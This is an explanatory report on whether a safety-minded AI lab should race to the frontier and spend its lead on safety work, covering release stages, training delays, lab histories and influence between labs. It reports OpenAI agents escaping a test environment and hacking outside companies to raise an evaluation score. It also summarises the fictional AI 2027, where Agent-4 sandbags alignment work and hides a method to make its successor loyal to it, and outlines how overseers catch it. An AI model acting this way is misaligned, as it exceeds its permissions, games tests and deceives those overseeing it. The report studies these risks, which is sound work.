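# Building AI first to gain time for safety: the lead-time argument, its critics, and staged or open release

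## Releases, leads and the time they leave for safety

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Leaders of several labs say the technology could do great harm, either because people misuse it or because the systems act in ways their developers never intended. Reducing these dangers takes time for research and testing, but the labs compete with one another, and a rival may overtake a lab that stops to do this work.

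Some developers and their supporters argue that a careful lab should build the most advanced AI first, then use the months before its rivals catch up to make that AI safe. Critics answer that such a lab speeds up the whole field and seldom leads by many months. How a lab releases its models matters to both sides, because a release can give rivals part of what they need to catch up.

### From training to published weights

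A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of billions of numbers called weights. The developer first adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, a stage called pretraining. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding flaws in software, covers both stages and notes that the company takes "snapshots" of a model during training. Early signs in training suggested to Anthropic that Mythos Preview would be very capable. Rivals could not see these signs, because at this stage they learn about a model only if employees talk or somebody steals the weights.

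A new model's first users are usually the lab's own staff. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its employees on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review, the first of its kind at the company, to check that the model would not damage Anthropic's own computer systems. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as other models that staff appear to have used before the public could. Researchers disagree about what "internal deployment" covers. Some use the phrase only for models that nobody outside the company can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) applies it instead to any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research, and calls those that outsiders cannot use "unreleased models". The distinction is useful here because a lab can also gain a great deal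 from using a publicly available model internally.

A lab that uses its best model internally gains mostly faster research. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. In its full form, the systems would need no human guidance. A partial form already exists. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. This is why *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) places internal use "upstream" of public release. A lab's private choices about its best model affect which public systems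 appear later, and when.

Outsiders may see less of this stage in future. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. Participants also named pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting.

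The next stage, if the lab chooses to have it, is restricted access. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, under terms that limit its use to cybersecurity. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's programme for these partners, aimed to give defenders of important software a head start over attackers. A rival learns from such an announcement that the capability is possible and, if the company publishes benchmark scores with it, as Anthropic did, roughly how strong it is. Restricted access can also include rivals. Google, which builds its own frontier models, was among the launch partners.

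With general access, anyone who pays or signs up can use the model in an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The model still runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, enforce its rules and cut users off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces this arrangement, called "structured access", to the researcher Toby Shevlane. One model can be at two stages of release at once. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Claude Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, are the same underlying model. Safeguards block or limit Fable in risky areas of biology and cybersecurity.

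Rivals learn much more about a model once they can query it. They can measure it closely and try distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation lets a follower catch up cheaply. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected labs to hold back their largest models partly for this reason, and to sell cheaper models distilled from them.

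In the last step, open release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable computers can run, study and alter the model. Rivals can then use the model itself instead of imitating it. The developer cannot take the weights back, though supporters of open release see a benefit in putting the technology beyond the control of a few companies.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged these choices on a scale of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. Staged release, which became well known with OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, means giving access in steps, by model size or user group, with checks between the steps. Writers use the phrase for two different things. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a developer that gradually lets more people use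 a hosted model, and also one that starts with an API and publishes the weights later. If something goes wrong, the first developer can go back a step at any point, but the second can do so only until it publishes the weights.

### Three kinds of lead

Lead time is how long it would take the nearest rival to match the leading developer's most capable model, whether or not that model has been released. Most public comparisons, however, cover only released models. Between 24 February and 7 April 2026, for example, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview while outsiders judged the company by the weaker Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone who ranked the labs by their products in March would have misjudged Anthropic's position, and may have misjudged its rivals' too, since they could also have had unreleased models.

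A lead in public products brings customers and revenue, but the lead-time argument depends on a lead in unreleased models, which determines how long a lab has before someone else can build the same thing. Outsiders can only estimate that lead. According to ABC News, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that the leading US labs are usually a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months.

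Safety knowledge is separate from the other kinds of lead. A lab may know better than its rivals how to test a model, train it to behave well or block misuse, and still have the weaker model. More worryingly, a lab far ahead in capability may have no idea how to control what it has built. Unlike with the other leads, a safety-minded lab has reason to share its safety knowledge. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, counts on other companies adopting the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. However, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects in *How to pace the US frontier* that most research will mix safety and capabilities work. If so, a lab that publishes its safety methods in full may also help its rivals build stronger models.

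### Delaying a release and delaying training

Journalists often describe a lab as "pausing" or "holding back" without saying what has stopped. An invented example shows why this detail matters. Two labs, Alder and Birch, each need six months to train a model, and each starts on the next model as soon as it finishes the last. Alder finishes a model in January. Birch finishes an equally good one in May, so Alder's lead time is four months. The table shows three options for Alder.

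| Alder's choice | Public gets the current model | Alder finishes its next model | Birch matches that next model | Alder's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | January | July | November | 4 months |
| Hold back the release for three months | April | July | November | 4 months |
| Start the next training run three months late | January | October | November | 1 month |

Holding back the release gives Alder three months to test the current model and build safeguards before outsiders use it. Alder loses three months of sales but keeps its lead, which may even grow because its researchers can work with the finished model while Birch cannot distil it. The next, more dangerous model still arrives in July.

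If Alder instead starts training its next model late, customers get the current model at once and notice nothing until the summer. Alder gives up three months of its four-month lead, but its researchers get three more months to study the current model before a stronger one exists. Alder is spending its lead, or "burning" it as some writers say, by using the time for safety work and accepting that rivals catch up.

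The table leaves out acceleration, which is how much sooner other developers reach a given capability because of one developer's work or releases. Suppose Birch distils Alder's model as soon as it goes on sale in January, and this brings each of Birch's dates forward by one month. Birch then matches Alder's next model in October. If Alder started its training run late, it also finishes in October and has no lead.

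Anthropic has recently tried both kinds of delay. It limited release by keeping Mythos Preview from general sale. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. Products already on sale remain available (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company also plans a third kind of delay. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This slows the feedback from one model to the next without changing the release date or the start of the next training run.

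A six-week delay may slow progress by less than six weeks, because engineers can use the time to improve their methods or prepare data, and then train faster. The AI Futures Project sees a similar weakness even in a government-enforced pause, since companies might generate training data ahead of time. The effect of a delay therefore depends on what staff do during it. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety projects, Rojas reported. This makes it more likely that the delay will actually slow progress.

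### Why safety work needs time, and why few labs stop alone

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, which labs cannot yet do reliably. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

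Some of the work that might prevent such failures has to wait until the model exists, because testers need a model to test and engineers need to know what it can do before they can tell which safeguards it requires. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further adjustment before it released GPT-4. Alignment research is more open-ended, and nobody can say in advance how long it will take. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little about those dangers by studying them. Current models do show such behaviour, and he believes that an extra year or two of study before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a month of delay is worth more now than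 it was then. But as recursive self-improvement speeds up research, a rival can also make more progress in each month that a lab waits.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, observed in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that careful development takes money and time, and that the delay is especially damaging to a company where the first to market gains a lasting advantage. The first company may hire scarce talent, for example, or win customers who are reluctant to switch. They added that this advantage is not guaranteed, because latecomers can copy the front-runner's research and sometimes do better. They also doubted that AI development has a finishing line, and thought it might be a perpetual race in which companies speed up merely to stay in front.

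A lab that pauses alone takes on all the disadvantages of pausing, while its rivals may carry on and build the dangerous system anyway. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each fears being the only one to do so. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic also judged in June 2026 that a single lab's pause would accomplish much less than a coordinated one, because the lab would fall behind without making the world safer.

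People who accept all this still disagree about what a careful lab should do. The essayist Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, prefers a global pause, but as a fallback he wants safety-minded companies to get as far ahead as they can and then use the lead for alignment research. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts such plans by the time they provide: ten years with strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures a lead, and two to nine months if a leading company has to rely on its own lead. Amodei gives influence as another reason to be at the frontier. He describes a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety practices, and he denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Among the critics, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the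 Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, and CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects the company to end up with less than a month of lead to use. Supporters of open release would publish the weights and give up the lead. Others want every lab to adopt pacing at the same time, deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities improve without stopping development. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for pacing.

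## The case for building first and spending the lead on safety

Alexander's fallback, to get ahead and then use the lead for alignment research, rests on five premises:

1. Somebody will build very capable AI soon, whatever any one developer decides.
2. Some developers are more careful than others.
3. A careful developer can get ahead of the rest.
4. A month of safety research achieves more with the most advanced models in hand.
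5. Once ahead, the careful developer will stop advancing and do that research until its rivals catch up.

A developer that believes all five claims should compete, because staying out would only leave the lead to a less careful developer. Amodei denies that this is Anthropic's strategy, but versions of the argument appear in the early thinking of DeepMind and OpenAI, and people still write detailed plans based on it.

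The argument that somebody will build the technology anyway must also show that they would build it about as soon. A lab that brings dangerous AI forward by several years has caused part of the problem it set out to solve, even if a rival would have built it eventually. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, also doubts that somebody will inevitably build it. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down over safety or ethics, including nuclear power, human cloning and strep A vaccines. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Her examples show that restraint is possible, though few of these technologies attracted nearly as much money as AI does now.

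Grace reports Alexander's worry that people who criticise AI companies mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful ones, so the reckless ones build AI first. A careful lab that holds back could also let reckless ones build it first.

Getting ahead takes money. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, found that frontier models cost a great deal to train and little to run, which favours a market with one or a few producers. Being first brings large advantages, but a company keeps them only by continuing to invest heavily in products, marketing and distribution. A careful lab therefore has to behave much like its competitors while it is trying to pass them. The paper also offers some support for the claim that a lab can do more for safety once it leads. Competition may push companies to release products sooner and invest less in safety, whereas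 a company with few close rivals may find it easier to take accidents and misuse into account.

Safety research could achieve more with advanced models partly because, as Amodei argues, researchers can study dangerous behaviour directly. The strategy that would follow, as Grace describes it, is to get as close as possible to dangerous AI, then stop and do the safety work. Advanced models can also do much of the research themselves. This could help far more than having better models to study, but researchers would have to rely on the models while still trying to establish whether they can be trusted.

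The premise that the leading lab will stop is a prediction about how people behave under pressure. By the time it has to decide, the lab will have spent billions of dollars getting ahead, and its investors and customers will expect the next model. It must also judge how far behind its rivals are, usually without seeing their unreleased models.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2010. His aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. Google bought the company in 2014, and it later became Google DeepMind. Hassabis led it until August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive, Fortune reported.

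In a March 2022 episode of *DeepMind: The Podcast*, the presenter, Hannah Fry, asked Hassabis whether the company had a responsibility to pause at some point. "Potentially," he replied. He had always imagined that as AI systems neared a "gray zone" before AGI, it might be best to stop pushing their performance so that researchers could analyse them in minute detail and perhaps prove mathematically what their limits were. He wanted the world's best scientists to join in, and had already raised the idea with the mathematician Terence Tao. He said signs that the time was near included an AI system producing a new scientific theory that holds up, or finding its own problem to solve.

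He did not explain how DeepMind would keep its lead during the pause, or what would make other developers wait. In an online discussion of the interview, one reader asked how Hassabis could be sure that the signs would appear before AGI, with enough time left to do the mathematics, and why the scientists should not start on it right away. Another doubted that he had the power to pause, and expected Google to ignore DeepMind's safety committee as soon as large sums were at stake.

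A pause by one company is easier if nobody else is close. According to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Hassabis hoped the best developers would work as a single team, but the founding of OpenAI ended that hope. Notes on a later interview, *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, show that he kept a version of this idea. He thought a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory, would be the safest way to complete the last few years of work on AGI.

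By July 2026, Hassabis was turning to government. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes his proposal for a body funded by industry, staffed by technical experts and overseen by the US government. He warned that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber capabilities and pose even graver biological and nuclear threats. Pausing DeepMind's own work would not reduce the risk from those models.

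OpenAI's founders started from the belief that nobody could prevent AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing it. He thought "almost definitely not", and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails released through a lawsuit between the two men and through OpenAI's own posts. A month later Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement".

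Hassabis imagined pausing for safety, yet OpenAI's founders considered him a danger. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other founders, later told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". In the same message, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, they shared his concern that Hassabis might create one, and added that Musk should not be in a position to do so either. It is much easier to agree that some developers are more careful than others than to agree on which ones, and each new lab that trusts only itself adds another competitor.

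The new competitor also had an immediate effect on hiring. On the day OpenAI announced itself in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers for OpenAI's recruits. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk asked for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. Higher salaries do not by themselves bring dangerous AI closer, but the emails show how quickly a lab with safety among its founding aims began to act as if it were in a race.

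The founders wrote much less about what OpenAI would do once it was ahead. In November 2015, according to emails OpenAI has published, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. This rule could delay a release but would not stop training. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, since publishing everything could help an unscrupulous developer with a lot of hardware build an unsafe system. Such secrecy would protect a lead, but he did not propose using the lead to gain time for safety. Brockman even thought it would be safer to have many AI agents of about the same ability, because they could keep any one bad actor in check. OpenAI's 2018 Charter added a promise to stop competing under certain conditions.

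### Clymer's plan for a responsible developer

The idea became much more specific as the technology came closer. Safety researcher Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) sets out a plan for an imaginary responsible developer called Magma. Magma cares only about preventing a takeover, by AI systems or by people who control them, and is willing to do dangerous things to prevent it. Clymer assumes that Magma is within a few months of the frontier in early 2025, that AI could automate AI research within three years, and that vastly superhuman systems might follow within another year.

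Magma first improves its models at close to full speed, avoiding any safety work that would slow it by more than about 5%. Most of its safety budget goes to preparing for later models. Staff publish evidence of dangerous behaviour to raise awareness, develop ways to get reliable safety research from AI systems, and start on security strong enough to keep governments from stealing the weights. Clymer argues against slowing down yet because the models of this period probably pose little extreme risk and rivals would be unlikely to slow down in response. Faster progress also brings Magma better AI researchers, more convincing demonstrations of danger, more money and computing power, and more influence over governments.

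The balance changes as models improve, because each advance adds more risk and limits on safety make the extra capability harder to use. Clymer puts the turning point roughly where AI makes AI software research three times as fast as it was with 2024 systems. He calls this figure "fairly arbitrary" and suggests that overall progress, which also depends on computing power, might then be about 1.5 times as fast. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in 2026 as a year earlier. This measures something slightly different, but if the figures are even roughly comparable, Clymer's turning point may already have passed.

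Beyond it, Clymer expects that Magma should slow down considerably at some stage, but he finds it hard to say when. What Magma aims for depends on its rivals:

- If the leading developers might agree to pause together for several months or longer, Magma always chooses this.
- If they will not agree and Magma is among the leaders, it works towards handing its research over to AI systems that are at least as capable and trustworthy as its own staff.
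- If they will not agree and Magma is clearly losing, it gives up its place in the race. It may stop all capabilities work, move its chips and staff to safety, and campaign for governments to step in.

Clymer calls the last choice "self-destruction". He thinks the sacrifice would make Magma's warnings more credible, since officials might otherwise suspect a lagging company of trying to slow the leader down. But one reader guessed that other labs would ignore a lagging company that shut down. The same reader gave perhaps a 15% chance that the most important developers would listen if the leader shut down and explained why.

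If Magma is ahead but has no deal, it never quite stops, because it uses the time to have AI systems do the safety research and eventually take over the job. Clymer calculates that eight months of research at ten times the normal speed would produce more than six years of progress. But he also expects labs to waste much of this help if it arrives suddenly, because few people have worked out how to check whether an AI system's safety research is any good. The value of a month of lead would then depend on preparations Magma made years earlier, while it was still racing.

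### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of how a company might spend its lead. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses its models to speed up its own research. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. DeepCent, a Chinese rival helped by the stolen weights of an earlier OpenBrain model, is two months behind.

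OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is working against them. When the company adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do the work badly. The team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to its predecessor. Others in the company answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the lead. After a whistleblower tells the press, a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down.

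| Month | What happens at OpenBrain | Position against DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Shuts down Agent-4, returns to older models and trains the weaker Safer-1 | Ahead, but the gap is closing |
| November 2027 | Receives most of the computing power of five trailing US companies | Ahead, but the gap is closing |
| December 2027 | Continues alignment research with Safer-1 | Level |
| January 2028 | Has Safer-2, which the authors describe as aligned | About level |
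| February 2028 | Has Safer-3, which makes AI research 200 times as fast | Ahead of DeepCent's 150 times |

After the vote, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but closes the shared memory through which its half a million copies coordinate, so that they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, increasing its alignment expertise fivefold. The researchers take frozen copies of Agent-4 from previous weeks and ask each the same questions in isolation. The copies can no longer agree on a story, and their contradictions reveal that Agent-4 has been hiding a method for understanding how AI systems work internally, which it wanted to use to make the next system loyal to itself.

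The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in plain English. This makes it much less capable than Agent-4, which could make AI research 70 times as fast, compared with 20 times for Safer-1. Safer-1 still has the wrong goals, but it cannot plot for long without someone noticing. Its readable reasoning also lets researchers try many training methods and see which goals each one produces, and they use what they learn to build Safer-2.

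A two-month lead is not enough for all this. DeepCent catches up in December, before OpenBrain has an aligned system. OpenBrain recovers only because the US president has used emergency powers to raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%. By February, American cyberattacks are also slowing Chinese progress by 40%. The story therefore gives limited support to the idea that a company's own lead is enough. It is also fiction, and its authors wrote this branch to give a more hopeful ending than their first, in which the race continues.

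Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer slowing down to racing, but they do not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan. Their team has since published a scenario it would recommend, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox (2026) summarise. In it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway self-improvement. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade of alignment work that does not have to fit into a two-month lead.

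### A break-even sum

The argument depends on whether a careful developer's lead adds more safety work than its entry into the race takes away. The following calculation is this report's own illustration and uses invented numbers.

If the careful developer stays out, its rivals reach a dangerous level of capability at month T, and safety researchers have T months of ordinary work before then. If it enters, the extra competition and the ideas it spreads bring the rivals' date forward by A months, to T − A. The careful developer arrives L months before them, at T − A − L. It then spends a share f of its lead on safety before it moves on to stronger models. With the advanced model to study and to help, each month of this research is worth k ordinary months, so the lead adds kfL. The safety work done before anyone passes the dangerous level is then:

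T − A − L + kfL

This is more than T only if kfL is larger than L + A. The table compares kfL with L + A for several sets of values.

| Case | L | A | k | f | Gained: kfL | Lost: L + A | Net months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer spends its whole lead | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 | +2 |
| Developer spends half its lead | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 7 | −2.5 |
| Lead is only one month | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
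| Entry speeds rivals up by only one month | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 | +0.5 |
| AI makes safety research ten times as fast | 3 | 4 | 10 | 0.5 | 15 | 7 | +8 |

In the first case, entry adds two months of safety work. If the developer spends only half its lead on safety, entry removes two and a half months, even though its technology, its rivals and the length of its lead are the same. The world is then less prepared than if the developer had never entered, however good its intentions. With these values, entry adds time for safety work only if the developer spends more than seven-ninths (about 78%) of its lead on it.

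Dividing both sides by L gives kf > 1 + A/L. The developer's entry can therefore do a lot of harm if its lead is short compared with the time by which it speeds up everyone else. With a one-month lead and a four-month acceleration, each month of research with the advanced model would have to be worth more than five ordinary months, even if the developer spent its entire lead on safety.

The last row uses Clymer's tenfold speedup, which makes entry look good even when the developer spends half its lead. In *AI 2027*, Safer-1 makes AI research 20 times as fast. People who expect speedups this large have good reason to care less about a few months of acceleration. However, these figures are for research done largely by AI, and the calculation should use the speed of safety research that people can trust. Agent-4 could speed up AI research more than three times as much as Safer-1, but it deliberately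 did some of its alignment work badly, so k for that work could have been close to zero or negative.

The sum also treats all months of safety work as equally useful. If alignment requires a particular discovery, two extra months may make no difference or may determine whether alignment succeeds, which is why Greenblatt estimates the risk of takeover for different leads instead of counting months. Rivals reach the dangerous level at T − A, and the leader's safety research makes their systems safer only if they use it. The leader's model is dangerous even while it is on the company's computers, because it might escape or somebody might steal it, as DeepCent did with OpenBrain's earlier system. Governments and the public also have less time to prepare when the date moves earlier, whatever the lab does with its lead.

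The sum counts only the safety work done before anyone passes the dangerous level. The most important thing it leaves out is who passes that level first, and including this would strengthen the case for entry. A more careful developer might use the same safety knowledge better, watch its systems more closely, refuse dangerous customers or warn the government sooner. If having such a developer in front is worth as much as v months of ordinary safety work, entry helps when kfL + v is larger than L + A, and the developer that spends half its lead needs v to be more than two and a half months. Supporters may well think v is far larger. But a large v could also justify entry even if the developer never spent any of its lead, and the case would then depend mostly on whether the developer really is more careful than its rivals and stays that way while competing with them.

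## The case for staying at the frontier to influence other labs

A careful developer might also make AI safer without using up a lead, or even having one, if other companies copy what it does. It only needs to be at or near the frontier, where it competes with other labs for staff and customers and where lawmakers ask for its advice. If its influence makes every lab more careful, it matters less which of them first builds a dangerous system.

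### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei presents this as the reasoning behind Anthropic's founding. The company would build AI carefully and publish its safety methods so that other labs could adopt them. Its detailed risk reports would help the public oversee the industry. Its good practices would attract talented people, which would push other companies to match those practices.

Hiring shows how this pressure might work. Many people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody coordinates it, and he thinks people underestimate it for that reason.

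This is his own account, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies that adopted them. Mowshowitz likes the effect but worries that the signal is sometimes false. Candidates for jobs at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may cite X whether or not they care about it, and rivals then overestimate how much X matters to recruits.

Pressure of this kind should work best for practices that outsiders can see and rivals can easily copy. A lab that loses an engineer because it publishes no safety reports can publish one within weeks. But if the engineer leaves because a competitor has delayed a training run, matching that delay could set the lab back by months, and it may prefer to lose the engineer. Amodei himself now wants legislation to slow frontier development.

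Amodei has said that his strategy "does not mean rushing to build safe AI faster" than careless rivals. CA23 nevertheless infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company means to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause for alignment research, and then build far more powerful systems. Seeking a lead and seeking influence could look alike for years, because both require frontier models, huge amounts of computing power and constant hiring. But if rivals keep pace, a lab that wanted a lead to gain time for safety research has failed, while one that wanted influence can still succeed if those rivals have become more careful.

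Amodei admits to a "real tension" in his strategy, because the leading company can do more to get others to improve, but being ahead also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage this tension and has made many mistakes, though he thinks its record supports the strategy overall.

### Karnofsky's careful lab

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a more modest case in 2023. He imagined a lab that was at least moderately competitive and cared much more about alignment than its peers. He acknowledged at the time that his wife's shares in Anthropic and OpenAI might affect his views. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, and Karnofsky later joined the company.

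Such a lab could earn money to pay for alignment research. It could try out new ways to govern itself or protect its weights, and other labs would find it much easier to copy something that already worked than to invent their own. Its staff would gain experience and credibility that they could later take to other companies or into government. Karnofsky thought the lab need not speed up the field much, as long as it released nothing more advanced than others had already released.

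He expected voluntary safety standards to spread too. Once several leading labs had adopted one, a lab that stayed out would start to look odd and might struggle to attract staff and customers. He compared this to how farm animal welfare commitments have spread among companies. A government that later decided to regulate would probably hire the people who had worked on the standard and copy much of it. He thought even a vague standard that companies could evade would change their behaviour somewhat.

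Karnofsky agreed that a world in which many people help build frontier AI seems worse than one in which few do. But most of the people building it do not share his fear of catastrophe, so they would not stop just because he and others like him stayed out. He worried more about whether a lab's leaders could be trusted. Until AI systems become dangerous enough to threaten everyone, leaders can always argue that they must move fast and raise money now to do good later. He saw no foolproof way to tell in advance whether they would ever behave differently.

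One reader objected that Anthropic's existence had already brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mostly because it led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. Karnofsky replied that releasing a product some months early does not speed up the arrival of far more powerful AI by the same amount. He also thought that with many companies competing, each would feel pressure regardless of what any one of them did. He had worried more about acceleration in mid-2022, but thought one more lab made less difference after ChatGPT drew so much money and talent into the field.

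Karnofsky returned to the subject in a July 2025 interview, after he had joined Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he believes a frontier company can reduce risk by developing cheap, practical safety measures that others might adopt, trying out policies that regulators could then require, and gathering data on what advanced AI can do. His interviewer, Wiblin, also quotes him as saying that if Anthropic dropped out, rivals who do not care about the risks would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily hire people who want to work at the frontier.

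A lab does not have to be in first place to influence others. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, an early account based partly on conversations with the company's staff, described a plan to become one of the "top players". One reader understood why Anthropic might need large models for its research, but not why it had to compete with OpenAI and DeepMind. The author replied that the best models cost more than donors would pay, so Anthropic needed investors and revenue, and that being a major company would give it more credibility with policymakers. According to this account, the plan made sense only if the benefits of Anthropic's alignment research and its influence on other labs outweighed the harm from accelerating AI development, and if the company was willing to give up profit, brilliant recruits or investors' goodwill to keep the benefits greater than the harm.

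### Practices that have spread between labs

In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, his notes on the company's 2023 statement of its beliefs, Matuschak complained that the statement never explained why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. There is now some evidence that they do.

The best-known example is the published safety framework, in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what protections it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three link stronger protections to more dangerous capabilities, and the order of publication fits the idea that Anthropic's rivals followed its lead.

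But others also promoted policies of this kind, including METR, then called ARC Evals. The British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might well have written theirs without Anthropic, perhaps later or with less in them.

Influence is easier to trace with technical methods, because researchers cite the work they build on. In 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, a way of training a model with feedback from an AI system that follows written principles. Google researchers studied training with AI feedback the following year and credited Anthropic with introducing it. But AI feedback also costs less than human labelling, so a rival had good reason to use it even if it cared little about safety.

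Laws can reach companies that would never copy a competitor voluntarily. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, a practice that had been voluntary. Anthropic endorsed the bill, although it would have preferred federal rules. The bill also drew on advice from academics and industry experts whom the governor had convened, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic's support mattered.

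A more recent example is embedded evaluators, outside experts who get access to a lab much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to admitting them before any rule required it. As Amodei points out, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then advocated similar steps across the industry. This suggests influence, though the Accord's recommendation does not show that other labs have let evaluators in.

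CA23, who considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, still grants that the company has "probably counterfactually improved" some competitors' safety practices, meaning that those practices would be worse if Anthropic did not exist. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. But the examples concern what labs publish, how they train and whom they let in. None of these forces a lab to slow down much, so the examples are weak evidence that one company could persuade another to accept a long delay by setting an example.

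### Calvin's charges and Amodei's reply

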